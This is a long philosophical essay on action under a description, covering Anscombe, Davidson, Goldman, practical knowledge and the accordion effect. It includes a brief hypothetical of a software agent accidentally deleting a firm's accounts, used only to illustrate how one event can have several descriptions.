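# Action Under a Description and Basic Actions: Anscombe, Goldman and the Attribution of Intentions to Agents

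## One event described in several ways

Philosophers of action study what it is to do something, rather than have something happen to you, and how a person's reasons explain what she does. Much of their work starts from the observation that a single stretch of behaviour can be described in many ways, and that a person may act intentionally under one description but not under another. The standard example comes from a 1963 paper by Donald Davidson, reprinted in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). A man at home flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. He also alerts a prowler outside that someone is home, though he does not know the prowler is there.

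How many things did the man do? Which of them did he do intentionally? And which did he do by doing which?

The man flipped the switch intentionally, and he turned on the light intentionally, since that was why he flipped the switch. He did not alert the prowler intentionally, because he had no idea there was one. Whether he illuminated the room intentionally is less clear than it seems. Davidson remarks that the man's wanting to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but not why he alerted the prowler or illuminated the room. No doubt most people who turn on a light also want a bright room, but that is a separate desire, and Davidson doesn't mention it.

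It is harder to say how many actions the man performed. Davidson says that he "need not have done four things, but only one", which has four descriptions. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had already held in *Intention* (1957) that the same action can have many descriptions, and that the agent may know of it under some of them and not others. Alvin Goldman, an American philosopher writing in 1970, counted several acts where they counted one, with each act generating the next. So anyone who uses the phrase "the same action under different descriptions", which is common in the field, is already taking Anscombe and Davidson's side.

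The choice of description matters for blame because we mostly hold people responsible for what they do intentionally and can control, as the University of Notre Dame's teaching page *Anscombe's Intention* points out. That is why "I didn't mean to do that" works as a defence. Davidson observes that we typically accuse someone by saying merely that he did something, and excuse or justify him by saying what he intended. The man did alert the prowler, but "I was only turning on the light" is a good reply. Similar questions come up about software. Suppose a language-model agent (a language model connected to tools so that some of its output runs programs or edits files) runs one command that frees disk space and erases a firm's only copy of its accounts. "It cleared some space" and "it destroyed the accounts" are both true. Anyone who wants to explain the episode, or to decide who should answer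 for it, has to ask which description bears on why the command ran, and whether a program's behaviour can be given that kind of explanation at all.

### Events, types and tokens

An event is a particular happening with a place and a date, such as last Tuesday's thunderstorm. Events have causes and effects, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* gives this as a central reason for counting actions as events. A burglar's entering the house may cause me to turn on the light, and my turning on the light may startle the burglar. Some recent writers prefer to call actions processes, because someone who is buttering toast can still speed up, get distracted or never finish, and none of this is possible once an event is complete, though the difference is hard to notice in an action as brief as flipping a switch.

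Many events in a person's life are not actions. In "Agency" (1971), Davidson describes a morning on which the sound of a violin woke him, and he washed, dressed, went downstairs, turned off a light in the hall, and stumbled on the edge of a rug. Washing and dressing were things he did, but the stumble happened to him, though he allows that a deliberate stumble counts as something a person does. Ludwig Wittgenstein had posed the general problem by asking, in effect, what more there is to raising my arm than its going up.

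Davidson follows other philosophers in calling anything a person does intentionally an action, and he concedes in a footnote that we might not call the unintentional alerting of the prowler an action. But he warns against inferring that the alerting is something different from the flipping of the switch, such as a mere consequence of it. Whether this warning is justified depends on whether we count the flipping and the alerting as one event or two.

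Counting actions requires a distinction between types and tokens. The word "noon" contains two letters if we count types, *n* and *o*, and four if we count tokens, the marks on the page. An act-type is a kind of thing that people can do, such as flipping a switch. An act-token is one particular doing of it, by one agent at one time. Both sides can agree that the man in the story did things of four types. They disagree about whether he performed a single act-token that belonged to all four types or a separate token of each.

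Ordinary English blurs this distinction, since "the things he did" can mean either. The philosopher Jennifer Hornsby avoids the confusion by using the word "action" only for the particular. Suppose Mary turns on the light by flipping the switch. Her action is a particular, while flipping the switch and turning on the light are different things she did. On Hornsby's view, taking account of different descriptions of Mary's action is simply taking account of the different things she did. Davidson prefers to speak of one action and its descriptions, and insists on distinguishing the action from any description of it.

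The distinction also applies to what people want. If the man turned on the light, he did so at a precise moment and in a particular way. His wanting to turn on the light had no such particular object. Davidson points out that any one of an indefinitely large number of actions would have satisfied it; presumably the man could have used the other hand or waited ten seconds. He wanted to do something of a certain type, but what came about was a token, or several, with many features he never thought about, one of which was that a prowler took fright.

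### Doing one thing by doing another

The man alerted the prowler by illuminating the room, illuminated the room by turning on the light, and turned on the light by flipping the switch. Philosophers call this the by-relation, and English speakers already have a fair grasp of it. The relation holds in only one direction, so he did not flip the switch by turning on the light. In a case like this one it is also transitive, so he alerted the prowler by flipping the switch. Doing two things at the same time is not enough for the relation to hold. If the man was humming while he flipped the switch, he did not flip the switch by humming, or hum by flipping the switch.

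The word "by" covers more than one kind of connection. Often the connection is causal. In an example from Davidson's "Agency", Smith burns down a house by setting fire to the bedding, and the fire in the bedding causes the fire in the house. Davidson takes another example from the philosopher A. I. Melden, in which a driver signals a turn by raising his arm. It is less natural to say that this driver causes a signal, because raising his arm just is how one signals, given the rules of the road and his approach to a corner.

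The word "by" also implies nothing about what the agent intended. Sentences with "by" answer "how?", while sentences with "in order to" answer "why?". The man turned on the light by flipping the switch, and he flipped the switch in order to turn on the light. He also alerted the prowler by turning on the light, but he did not turn on the light in order to alert anybody.

The by-relation also runs in the other direction, toward the man's body. He flipped the switch by moving his finger, but did he move his finger by doing something else? A basic action is an action that someone does not do by doing something else. Philosophers disagree over what "by doing something else" should mean and whether there are any basic actions.

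### Intensional contexts

The Roman orator Cicero is also called Tully. If Cicero denounced Catiline, then Tully denounced Catiline, because both names refer to the same man. But suppose a schoolgirl believes that Cicero denounced Catiline and has never come across the name "Tully". Most philosophers would say that it may then be false that she believes that Tully denounced Catiline. An intensional context is a place in a sentence where, as here, swapping two names or descriptions of the same thing can change whether the sentence is true. In an extensional context, such swaps never change this. "Intensional", spelled with an *s*, is a term from logic and does not mean "having to do with intentions", though both topics arise here.

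"Intentionally" creates an intensional context, in which replacing one description of a person with another can make a true sentence false. In Davidson's example from *Hamlet*, Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the arras, a wall hanging. The man is Polonius, but Hamlet does not intentionally kill Polonius, since he does not know who is there. Without the adverb, the replacement keeps the sentence true. If Hamlet killed the man behind the arras, he killed Polonius. Most adverbs also allow the replacement. If he killed the man behind the arras with a sword, he killed Polonius with a sword. Davidson concludes that intentional actions do not form a class in the way that killings with a sword do. If Hamlet's killing of the man and his killing of Polonius are the same killing, it would have to be both inside the class of intentional actions and outside it.

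The same is true of reasons. The man's reason for flipping the switch was that he wanted to turn on the light. Suppose that his flipping the switch was identical with his alerting the prowler. If we may exchange one phrase for the other, then his reason for alerting the prowler was that he wanted to turn on the light. But he had no reason for alerting the prowler, so we must reject either the identity or the exchange. Davidson keeps the identity and forbids the exchange, since he holds that a reason explains what someone did under one description and may not explain it under another. A philosopher who counts actions as Goldman does can allow the exchange and deny the identity.

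Davidson calls the context only "quasi-intensional" because a description of an action in it must still refer to something that happened, even though we cannot freely replace it with another description of the same action. "His reason for turning on the light was that he wanted to read" implies that he turned on the light, whereas "he wanted to turn on the light" does not imply that the light ever came on. Davidson compares a remark about George IV and the novelist Walter Scott, who published *Waverley* anonymously. If the king knew that the author of *Waverley* wrote *Waverley*, it does not follow that he knew that Scott wrote it.

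### Three uses of "intention"

Anscombe opens her book by dividing its subject into three heads, which later writers have mostly kept. The first is intention for the future, which the man has if he says at lunch, "I'm going to put the light on at six." The second is the intention with which he acts, as when he flips the switch at six with the intention of turning on the light. The third is intentional action. To say that he flips the switch intentionally is to describe the action without mentioning a further purpose.

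One of these can occur without the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but has not yet opened the book, and so seems to have an intention without any action. Someone may also do a thing intentionally and, when asked why, answer "for no particular reason". Anscombe accepts that this answer can make sense, though not for every action. But she finds it implausible that the word "intention" simply has three meanings, as "bank" has two, because she thinks there could be no intentional action if nobody ever had an intention for the future or acted with a further aim.

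It is still an open question how the three uses of "intention" are related. Davidson held in 1963 that acting with an intention was the most basic, and that to act intentionally was just to act with some intention. He expected that intending to do something later could easily be explained in terms of the other two. He later wrote that he had been wrong. He had found intending the hardest of the three to understand, and had come to think that the other two depend on it. Most philosophers have followed him in treating intention as a state of mind and using it to explain intentional action. Some of Anscombe's admirers disagree, and think that someone who intends to visit the zoo on Thursday is already, in a thin sense, in the process of going.

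The description matters in all three uses. At lunch, the man intended to turn on the light at six but did not intend to alert a prowler at six, however the two may later have been related.

### From Anscombe to Thompson

Anscombe came to the topic from arguments about killing. In "Mr Truman's Degree" she had argued that Harry Truman should not receive an honorary degree because he had used the atomic bomb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* traces her work on intention to her opposition to a view of what killing and harming are that she found implicit in such disputes. *Intention* (1957; second edition 1963) is a short book in 52 numbered sections. Its best-known example is a man who pumps poisoned water into a house. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) describes the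 book as the founding document of contemporary philosophy of action.

Davidson read "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which contains the light switch example, to the American Philosophical Association in 1963. Many philosophers then believed that a person's reasons could not be causes, so they would have denied that "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" gave a cause of his kneeling. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the history of the question, gives Davidson most of the credit for overturning that consensus. In "Agency", first presented in 1968 and published in 1971, he discussed what makes an event an action.

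Arthur Danto introduced the term "basic action" in articles of 1963 and 1965, and Goldman set out the many-act view in detail in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970). For years afterwards philosophers argued mainly about which actions are basic. The leading candidates were bodily movements, more complex skilled performances and bare acts of trying. A few philosophers doubted early on that any actions are basic. In *Life and Action* (2008), Michael Thompson gave an argument for this doubt that starts from the fact that someone who pushes a stone all the way across a yard also pushes it halfway.

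## Anscombe: an action is intentional under some descriptions and not others

Anscombe wrote in *Intention* that to understand intention, we need to look first at what a person physically does. She was rejecting the view that an intention is purely inside the mind, which can seem right because people form intentions they never act on. We can usually tell what a man is doing just by looking at him. McGinn, in *Wittgenstein and Anscombe's Intention*, gives examples such as "crossing the road" and "buying a ticket". The man himself would usually give the same description without stopping to think. Anscombe wanted to know what is special about descriptions like these.

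### The question "Why?"

Anscombe proposes that intentional actions are the ones to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2004) distinguishes three senses. If I tell you that the cafeteria is serving french fries and you ask why, you may want my evidence, such as a sign I saw. If I tell you that all the lights in the house went out, you want a cause, such as a blown fuse. If I tell you that a man suddenly left a lecture and went back to his office, you probably want his reason, which was that he needed more coffee. Anscombe is interested in this last sense.

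Anscombe can't simply define this question "Why?" as the one that asks for a person's reason for acting, because anyone who is puzzled by "intentional action" will be just as puzzled by "reason for acting". She also can't distinguish causes from reasons by saying that only causes come before an action. Someone who knocked a cup off a table may explain that she thought she saw a face at the window and jumped. This explanation refers to something earlier and seems to give a mere cause. But "he killed my father" also refers to something earlier, and it gives a reason when it answers "Why did you kill him?"

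Anscombe looks at answers that reject the question "Why?", such as "I was not aware I was doing that." A man who is sawing a plank may not know that it is oak, or that it belongs to Smith. If we ask him why he is sawing one of Smith's planks, he can truthfully say that he wasn't aware of it, and so he isn't sawing Smith's plank intentionally. Anscombe adds that sawing Smith's plank and sawing the plank in front of him are the same action. But if he told us in mid-stroke that he didn't know he was sawing a plank, we would have to guess what he meant, perhaps that he had never learned the word "plank".

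A person can also reject the question by saying that she noticed what she was doing only by observing it. Anscombe points out that we normally know the position of our limbs without observation. I don't use a tingle in my knee to work out that it is bent. She thinks we know our intentional actions without observation too. Speaks shows why she needs this second kind of rejection. Suppose a patient in physical therapy sees in a mirror that a machine is moving her arm in circles. She can't reject the question by saying she was unaware of the movement, but she is plainly not making it intentionally.

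Some things we know without observation are not intentional, such as the jerk of a leg as we fall asleep. Anscombe excludes the jerk because the sleeper does not know its cause without observation. A gasp at the hiss of a snake is harder to exclude, since the person who gasps can say at once what made her do it. Anscombe calls the hiss a "mental cause" and distinguishes it from a reason partly by asking whether ideas of good and harm come into the explanation. They do for revenge, which repays one harm with another, but not for the gasp. She admits that the line is sometimes blurred, as when someone says, "I put it down because he told me to." The answer "for no particular reason" does not reject the question "Why?" She compares it to answering "none" when someone asks how much money you have in your pocket.

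If this is a definition of intentional action, it has counterexamples. Speaks mentions a drunk who knows without observation that he is falling, and that he is falling because he is dizzy, but doesn't fall intentionally. Speaks also suspects that Anscombe has the explanation backwards. If I know without looking that I am walking to the refrigerator, this seems to be because I am doing it intentionally. But Anscombe may not have wanted a definition. Wiseman, in *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Intention*, argues that she was describing how we already use the concept of intention, and that readers have wrongly taken her book for the first draft of a theory. On that reading, a few counterexamples matter less than whether her question brings out something we rely on when we say what people are doing.

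### The man at the pump

Anscombe's main example is a man pumping water into the cistern of a house. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison whose effects nobody will notice until it is too late to cure them. The party chiefs who live in the house with their families control a great state and are exterminating the Jews. The poisoner thinks that better men will come to power if these people die, and he has explained all this to the man at the pump. As the man works, his arm goes up and down and various muscles contract. His arm casts a shadow on a rockery, and from one position the shadow looks like a face. The pump clicks in a noticeable rhythm. Anscombe asks what this man is doing.

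If we ask the man why he is moving his arm up and down, he will say that he is operating the pump. If we ask why he is doing that, he will say that he is replenishing the house's water supply. If we ask why again, he may say that the house needs water, then add under his breath that he wants to kill the people who live there. Each answer gives a wider description of what he is already doing. Moving his arm is operating the pump because his hand is on the handle; operating the pump is replenishing the supply because the pump feeds the cistern; and replenishing the supply is poisoning the inhabitants because there is poison in the source. Each description takes in more of his surroundings, but none requires him to make a further movement. In *The Intention of Intention*, Millgram (2026) compares these descriptions to nested Russian dolls.

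Anscombe labels the four descriptions A to D. Each later description gives an intention with which the man does what the earlier ones describe, so he moves his arm with the intention of poisoning the inhabitants. Each description also depends on the one before it but not on the one after. The man would still be operating the pump if the pipe led nowhere, but he could hardly be replenishing the supply, in this story, if he were not operating the pump. Anscombe concludes that he performs one action with four descriptions. She accepts saying either that he has four intentions, one for each description, or that he has one, the last on the list. She later realised that Aristotle had found the same order in practical reasoning, but starting from the other end. The man reasons from the death of the inhabitants to the movement of his arm, while his answers to "Why?" go in the opposite direction.

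The man has to see some connection between one description and the next. In another of Anscombe's examples, someone says he is going upstairs to get his camera, although he knows it is in the cellar, and we don't understand him. More generally, someone who says he is doing one thing so that another will happen can't calmly agree that the second won't happen if he does the first.

We can keep asking "Why?" after the man has told us about the poisoning. He will say that if these people die, the other lot will get in, and perhaps that they will bring about the Kingdom of Heaven on earth. But at some point his answers no longer describe what he is doing now. Anscombe's test is whether we can replace "he is doing this in order to do that" with "he is doing that", provided we observe nothing to show that he isn't. We can say that he is poisoning these people, even though nobody has drunk the water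 yet. But nobody who watched him pump would say that he was bringing about the Kingdom of Heaven, though he hopes for it.

Readers disagree about where this break comes. Millgram counts the change of government as something the man is doing and puts only the utopia beyond the break. The University of Notre Dame's page treats "saving the lives of hundreds" as a description of his action. Anscombe's series stops at the poisoning, and this seems the safest place, since who takes power depends on what many other people decide. She notices that even the poisoning raises a difficulty about when exactly he does it.

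The contraction of his muscles is not in the series because he doesn't know about it, or knows about it only from having studied physiology. Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, observes that we often know what we are doing under a broad description and not under a narrow one. I know that I am raising my arm but not which muscles are contracting. The shadow is not in the series either, because the man knows about it, if at all, only from having seen it. If he never noticed the rhythm, he will reject the question about that too. But Anscombe also imagines him saying that he found out how to beat out the rhythm and does it for fun, since the pump clicks anyway. He is then doing it intentionally, but it still has no place between A and D, because he doesn't do it in order to replenish the supply or to poison anyone. An action can therefore be intentional under a description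 outside the chain of means and ends that we were asking about.

### The hired man

Now suppose that the man knows about the poison but has no part in the plot, and that pumping water is his ordinary job. When we ask him why he is poisoning the inhabitants, he says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. He can't claim that he was unaware of the poison, but he gives none of the answers that Anscombe would take to show that the poisoning is intentional. He doesn't mention anything he hopes to achieve by it or any wrong he is avenging, and he doesn't say that he is doing it "for no particular reason". She concludes that he intentionally replenishes the water supply but does not intentionally poison anybody.

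Any murderer could claim that he was only doing his job, but Anscombe thinks that we can often find out whether he is telling the truth. Schwenkler's *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"* collects some of her tests. We might tell the man that the poison is old and won't work. If he meant to kill the inhabitants, he will probably be annoyed or look for fresh poison, whereas he won't much care if he was only doing his job. If he called away an inhabitant who was about to notice something odd about the water, he will need a believable reason, and the more such incidents he has to explain, the less we will believe him. These tests can fail, because he may hide his annoyance or drop the plan as soon as he hears that it isn't working.

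The hired man's answer doesn't make him innocent. In "Mr Truman's Degree", Anscombe wrote that someone who attacks military targets as carefully as he can is not necessarily a murderer, even if he is certain to kill some innocent people. But she also wrote that being unscrupulous about the possibilities can make the killing murder. A man who goes on pumping poison into a house because it is his job is presumably unscrupulous. She argues only that if we blame him, we should not blame him for poisoning the inhabitants intentionally.

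It also matters that we can test what he says. He can't choose his intention by making a silent speech to himself at the pump. Millgram quotes Anscombe's complaint about people who give money to a politician and tell themselves that it is just a mark of friendship. Telling themselves this might make it so if intention were a private act they performed alongside the giving.

She argues against such an extra feature in §19. Suppose that an intentional movement is a mere movement plus something else, the intention. She calls the movement by itself "preintentional", like the contraction of some muscles. The intention then has to determine under which description the movement is intentional. But if the intention is separate from the movement, why couldn't that be any description at all? Millgram suggests that someone chopping vegetables could then be intentionally commuting to work, or enlisting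 in the army.

Millgram doesn't expect this to persuade anyone who thinks intentions are states of mind, and he is probably right. Philosophers such as Michael Bratman think that an intention guides what a person does. A state that guides someone's chopping would have to be about chopping, or at least about something she could achieve by chopping, so it could not pick out just any description. Anscombe's argument works better against the politician's friend, who tries to attach a more respectable description to something he is doing for another reason.

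### What "under a description" does not mean

Oedipus was in the same position as Hamlet with Polonius. He intentionally struck a man on the road, and the man was his father, but he did not intentionally strike his father. If there was only one blow, it seems to have been both intentional and unintentional. We could avoid the contradiction by saying that there were two things, the blow-as-striking-a-man and the blow-as-striking-his-father, and that only the first was intentional.

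In "Under a Description" (1979), Anscombe says that it is a misunderstanding to treat one action under two descriptions as two things. She compares "under a description" with "qua", or "as". Suppose a woman receives one salary as a lecturer and another as a magistrate. She is still one person, not a woman-as-lecturer and a woman-as-magistrate who each get paid once. The words "as a lecturer" go with "receives a salary" and tell us what she receives it for. Likewise, "under the description 'striking a man'" goes with "intentional" and not with "the blow", so the same blow can be intentional under one description and not under another without contradiction.

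When Anscombe says that one action has many descriptions, she is not introducing a new kind of object. As Wiseman notes, she said that this "isn't a philosophical thesis at all". Later philosophers nevertheless attributed to her and Davidson the thesis that if a person does one thing by doing another, her doing the one is identical with her doing the other. Davidson remarked that this immediately raises the question of what the identical things are. Anscombe said she had "always balked at this question". Wiseman thinks she was entitled to balk, because she was describing how we talk about actions and not constructing a theory of what actions are. Perhaps she was, but if she says that the man at the pump performs one action, others can ask how she counts actions.

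### Knowing what one is doing

The man at the pump doesn't have to watch his arm to know that he is pumping. Anscombe calls this practical knowledge, the knowledge agents have of what they are intentionally doing, which they don't gain by observing themselves. To explain it, she imagines a man who goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the mistake is in what he put in the basket, and he can't correct it by crossing out "butter" and writing "margarine".

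Anscombe borrows from Thomas Aquinas the phrase that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". Schwenkler and several other readers take her to mean a formal cause, which makes some material into a thing of a certain kind. The phrase would sound like magic if it meant that knowing about an action sets it off. In Schwenkler's example, Vashti moves her hand, cracks an egg on the side of a bowl and makes a soufflé for her daughter's breakfast. Her understanding of how each movement serves the next makes them parts of one project. But Schwenkler thinks this account is incomplete, because Vashti's knowledge must also affect how her hand moves, and he adds that she uses it to keep her action on course.

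Some philosophers have suggested that we know our own movements through bodily sensation. Newstead replies that sensation comes too late, because sensory feedback takes about 20 to 50 milliseconds to reach the brain. A teacher who has planned what to write on the board knows what she will write before she starts. But this reply is incomplete, because the teacher needs more than a plan to know that legible words are appearing on the board.

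Anscombe saw this difficulty. In one of her examples, a man at a pump says he is replenishing the house's water supply, but no water is reaching the house because the pipe has a hole he doesn't know about. She accepts that what he says is not true. But elsewhere she imagines writing "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut, and says her knowledge would have been the same even if the chalk had failed and no words had appeared. How could she know she was writing something if she wasn't writing it? She answers, with Theophrastus, that "the mistake is in the performance, not in the judgment".

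Schwenkler doesn't think this answer is enough. He distinguishes the hole in the pipe, which he calls a practical failure, from a practical error, in which the man picks the wrong pump and fills the cistern of a different house. In both cases the man falsely believes that he is poisoning the party chiefs, so he doesn't have knowledge of any kind. Schwenkler thinks Anscombe's remark is right in that the man will respond to his mistake in a special way. Unless he gives up or decides to deceive us, he will mend the pipe or go to the other pump. If he had merely been wrong about the shadow on the rockery, he would just change his mind.

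### Succeeding without knowing

The hole in the pipe shows that someone can believe she is doing something when she isn't. Davidson, who held that an agent's reasons cause what she does, raised the opposite problem. A man presses hard as he writes because he intends to make ten legible carbon copies. He doesn't know that he is succeeding, or even believe it with any confidence. But if he is making ten legible copies, Davidson says, he is certainly doing it intentionally. In *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, Özaltun (2016) calls this the most influential criticism of Anscombe's view that an agent always knows what she is intentionally doing.

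Anscombe's defenders reply that practical knowledge is knowledge of an action in progress. Michael Thompson points out that someone who needed ten copies would normally check the bottom sheet and try again if it was too faint. He would know throughout that he was making ten copies, just as someone can know she is baking a cake even though the first batch of batter went wrong. Davidson's man seems to have only one attempt. Thompson compares him to someone who buys a lottery ticket, and Will Small compares him to an untrained runner who tries to run a mile in four minutes. Anyone who succeeds in this way is just lucky, so we shouldn't say he succeeded intentionally.

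Shepherd and Carter (2023), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, consider a skilled person who has only one attempt. Their example is the baseball player Albert Pujols, who had a batting average of .359 in 2003, meaning he got a hit in about 36% of his official attempts. The league average was .263. Suppose he swings with superb control and gets a hit. Surely he gets it intentionally, since otherwise hardly any baseball player ever does. But while he is swinging, he doesn't know that he is getting a hit. He often swings just as well and fails, so his belief could easily have been false, and such a belief is not knowledge. Shepherd and Carter conclude that we can do something intentionally at much lower odds of success than we would need in order to know that we are doing it.

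Pujols's hitting is a better example than the carbon copies, because his 212 hits that season are hard to attribute to luck. It also doesn't help to say that his action is still in progress, because the doubt is about whether this swing will produce a hit. Shepherd and Carter also cite an argument from Juan Piñeros Glasscock that doesn't depend on difficult feats. A man called Sisyphus is mopping a floor with water that gradually gets dirtier. At first he is cleaning the floor and knows it. By the end he is only moving dirty water around. If he always knew he was cleaning whenever he was, but could never know it just before his mopping stopped cleaning the floor, he would have to go on cleaning for ever. So at some moment he must be intentionally cleaning the floor without knowing that he is.

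The same problem arises for the man at the pump. Suppose the old pipe to the cistern bursts on most days, he has no idea of this, and today it happens to hold. He is intentionally replenishing the water supply, but he could so easily have been wrong that it is doubtful whether he knows he is doing it. In a 2019 book on Anscombe, which Shepherd and Carter quote, Schwenkler accepts that there are "unfavorable" situations of this general kind and that Anscombe's claim has exceptions, but he thinks such situations are very unusual. Shepherd and Carter think they are common, and mention a woman who cracks eggs and tries, often without success, not to let any yolk run down the side of the bowl.

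Several philosophers have proposed weaker conditions. Kieran Setiya suggests that whenever someone acts intentionally, she does *something* in the belief that she is doing it. The man with the carbon copies meets this condition, because he believes that he is writing. But Speaks notes that Setiya's condition doesn't determine which descriptions an action is intentional under. The man who flips the switch and alerts the burglar meets it too, although he doesn't alert the burglar intentionally.

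Carlotta Pavese proposes that there must be some means that the agent knows would give her a good enough chance of success. Pujols may well know this about his swing. Shepherd and Carter object that a pessimistic basketball player might think she has a 25% chance of scoring when she really has 50%. If she scores, she still scores intentionally. Pavese lets what counts as a good enough chance vary from task to task, so she could perhaps reply that 25% is enough for a difficult shot, and that the player knows her chance is at least that good.

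Schwenkler weakens a different part of Anscombe's view. He thinks Vashti can know that she is cracking the egg partly by seeing it crack, and that her knowledge is still practical if she uses it to guide what she does.

These proposals all concern what the agent knows, but we can also ask whether the question "Why?" still applies. If we ask Davidson's man why he is making ten copies, he will not reject the question. He might say, "I hope I am. They're for the committee." Anscombe explained that she meant the knowledge people deny having when they say, "Good heavens! I didn't know I was ringing it!" The man making the carbon copies would be pleased to learn that all ten were legible, but not surprised to hear that he had been trying to make them.

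## Davidson: one bodily movement, explained by the reasons that caused it

Davidson agreed with Anscombe that an action can be intentional under one description and not under another. In "Agency" he used this idea to say which events are a person's actions. An event is a person's action if and only if it is intentional under some description. This includes the many things people do unintentionally, because Davidson thinks that whoever does something unintentionally is also doing something intentionally, and that the two are the same event.

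### Three ways to spill coffee

If a man wants to spill his coffee and does so, the spilling is his action. Suppose instead that he wants to empty his cup, which he wrongly believes contains tea. He doesn't spill the coffee intentionally, but he does intentionally spill the contents of the cup. Davidson takes these to be one event under two descriptions, so spilling the coffee is still the man's action. If someone else jiggles his hand and the coffee spills, we may still say "he spilled the coffee", but the spilling was not intentional under any description, so it is not his action.

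Like the mistake about the tea, Hamlet's killing of Polonius passes the test because the same act was also his killing of the man behind the arras, which was intentional. Likewise, an officer who torpedoes the *Bismarck*, thinking it is the *Tirpitz*, has sunk the *Bismarck*, though not intentionally.

The test also explains why mistakes are actions. Nobody can intentionally misread a sign, although people can pretend to. But anyone who misreads a sign is reading it, and she reads it intentionally.

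Davidson denies that the test counts a man's tripping on a rug as an action just because he is intentionally walking into the dining room. He replies that an intentional movement caused the trip and was not identical with it. The man did trip himself, because he did something that made him trip. That was an unintentional action, and the trip was only its effect.

Whether an event is someone's action does not depend on how we describe it. Davidson denies that there is a class of intentional actions, but he thinks there is a class of actions. He also thinks this is why we can't decide in general whether knocking over a policeman is an action. It depends on the particular event, and we can't learn enough about the event from "he knocked over a policeman".

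Davidson was not satisfied with this test because it explains agency in terms of intention, which he found more obscure. He therefore looked for a mark of agency that did not mention intention.

### The accordion effect

Joel Feinberg noticed that we can stretch a description of what an agent did to include its results, and he compared this to playing an accordion. Fockner (2013), in *What is the accordion effect?*, repeats Feinberg's example in which Peter opens a door and startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies. We can say that Peter opened the door, that he startled Paul, or that he killed Paul. In the light-switch case, we can stretch the description from the man's moving his finger to his alerting the prowler. Davidson sums up the accordion effect by saying that "an agent causes what his actions cause".

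Davidson thinks that we can do this only with agents. If Jones swings a bat that strikes a ball, and the ball breaks a window, then Jones broke the window. But we don't say that the bat or its movement broke the window. We do say that the ball broke it, but Davidson takes this to be short for saying that the ball's motion caused the breakage. I doubt that ordinary speech is so strict. If a landslide dislodges a boulder and the boulder flattens a house, it is natural to say that the landslide destroyed the house.

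The accordion effect still depends on intention, because we can stretch the description of what the officer did to include the consequences only if he was doing something intentionally to begin with. If he presses a button to have a steward bring him tea, and the button fires the torpedo, he has sunk the *Bismarck*. But he hasn't sunk it if a wave throws him against the same button, although the consequences are the same. Davidson accepts that the effect works only in some cases, and that it doesn't explain what makes the original movement an action.

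Feinberg's own version was narrower, since it required a suitable verb. We have "kill" for causing a death, but no such verb for causing an accident by running a stop light. According to Fockner, Michael Bratman found this dependence on vocabulary artificial. Fockner replies that Feinberg was using the accordion effect in reverse. He started with sentences like "Peter killed Paul" and looked for the causal claim implicit in them, because he wanted to show that in saying what people did we hold them responsible for it. If someone says that Peter caused Paul's death, the causal claim is already explicit.

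### "The rest is up to nature"

Feinberg sometimes wrote as if stretching the accordion lengthened the action itself. Davidson thinks it lengthens only the description, and he argues for this with the example of a queen who kills a king by pouring poison into his ear.

Davidson argues that the queen's moving her hand and her killing the king were the same action. If the first were a separate action that caused the second, she would have caused herself to kill the king, which is not what she wanted to do or what happened. She would also have had something left to do once the poison was in his ear, but by then, Davidson says, she "has done her work; it only remains for the poison to do its".

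Davidson holds that the queen's killing of the king took no longer than the movement of her hand. In moving her hand, she was already doing something that caused his death. To do something that causes a death is to cause a death, and in a case like this, to cause a death is to kill. This is his reply to the view that the killing was one long event, beginning with the movement and ending with the king's death. A main objection to identifying the killing with the movement is that the queen would then have finished killing the king while he was still alive.

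Davidson calls basic actions "primitive actions" and argues that they are bodily movements, in a generous sense that covers standing still and perhaps even making a decision. If every other action is identical with some primitive one, then nobody ever performs an action of any other kind. He writes, "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature". In 1979 he added a note saying that this sentence is misleading out of context. If his argument is right, moving the earth is no more than moving one's body, even though it sounds like more. People do build dams and murder one another, and they do so by moving their bodies in circumstances where the movements have those effects.

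Some philosophers, such as Roderick Chisholm, have said that a bodily movement is mine because I cause it myself, in a way that does not reduce to one event's causing another. Davidson asks whether my causing the movement is an event separate from the movement. If it is a separate action, the movement was not primitive after all. If it is a separate event but not an action, we are trying to explain doing something by appeal to something even more mysterious. If it isn't separate, "I caused my action" tells us no more than "I did it". Davidson concludes that he cannot explain agency without intention.

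### Why a reason has to be a cause

According to Davidson's 1963 account of acting for a reason, a primary reason for an action consists of a pro attitude toward actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action, under a given description, is of that kind. The man flips the switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. Pro attitudes include desires, moral principles, social conventions and passing whims. They need not involve approval, since a man might have a lifelong urge to drink a can of paint, and finally give in to it, without ever thinking it was worth doing.

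We usually mention only one half of a primary reason, because the other is obvious. If someone says he is pulling up weeds because he wants a beautiful lawn, he doesn't need to add that he believes weeding will help.

Davidson's more controversial claim was that the primary reason causes the action. Many philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein thought that a reason instead explains an action by letting us redescribe it so that it makes sense. When we learn that a driver raised his arm in order to signal, we see his movement as signalling. Davidson agrees, but he thinks this leaves something out, because a person can have a reason for an action and perform it without acting for that reason. The driver may have been approaching a turn and known that he ought to signal, yet raised his arm to wave to a friend.

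The problem is clearer when someone has two reasons. Suppose a man who poisons Charles wants to save him pain and also wants him out of the way. Either desire would make sense of what he did, but he may have acted on only one. Davidson says that the reason he acted on is the one that caused him to do it. The man may be wrong about which it was, especially if he finds one motive more flattering.

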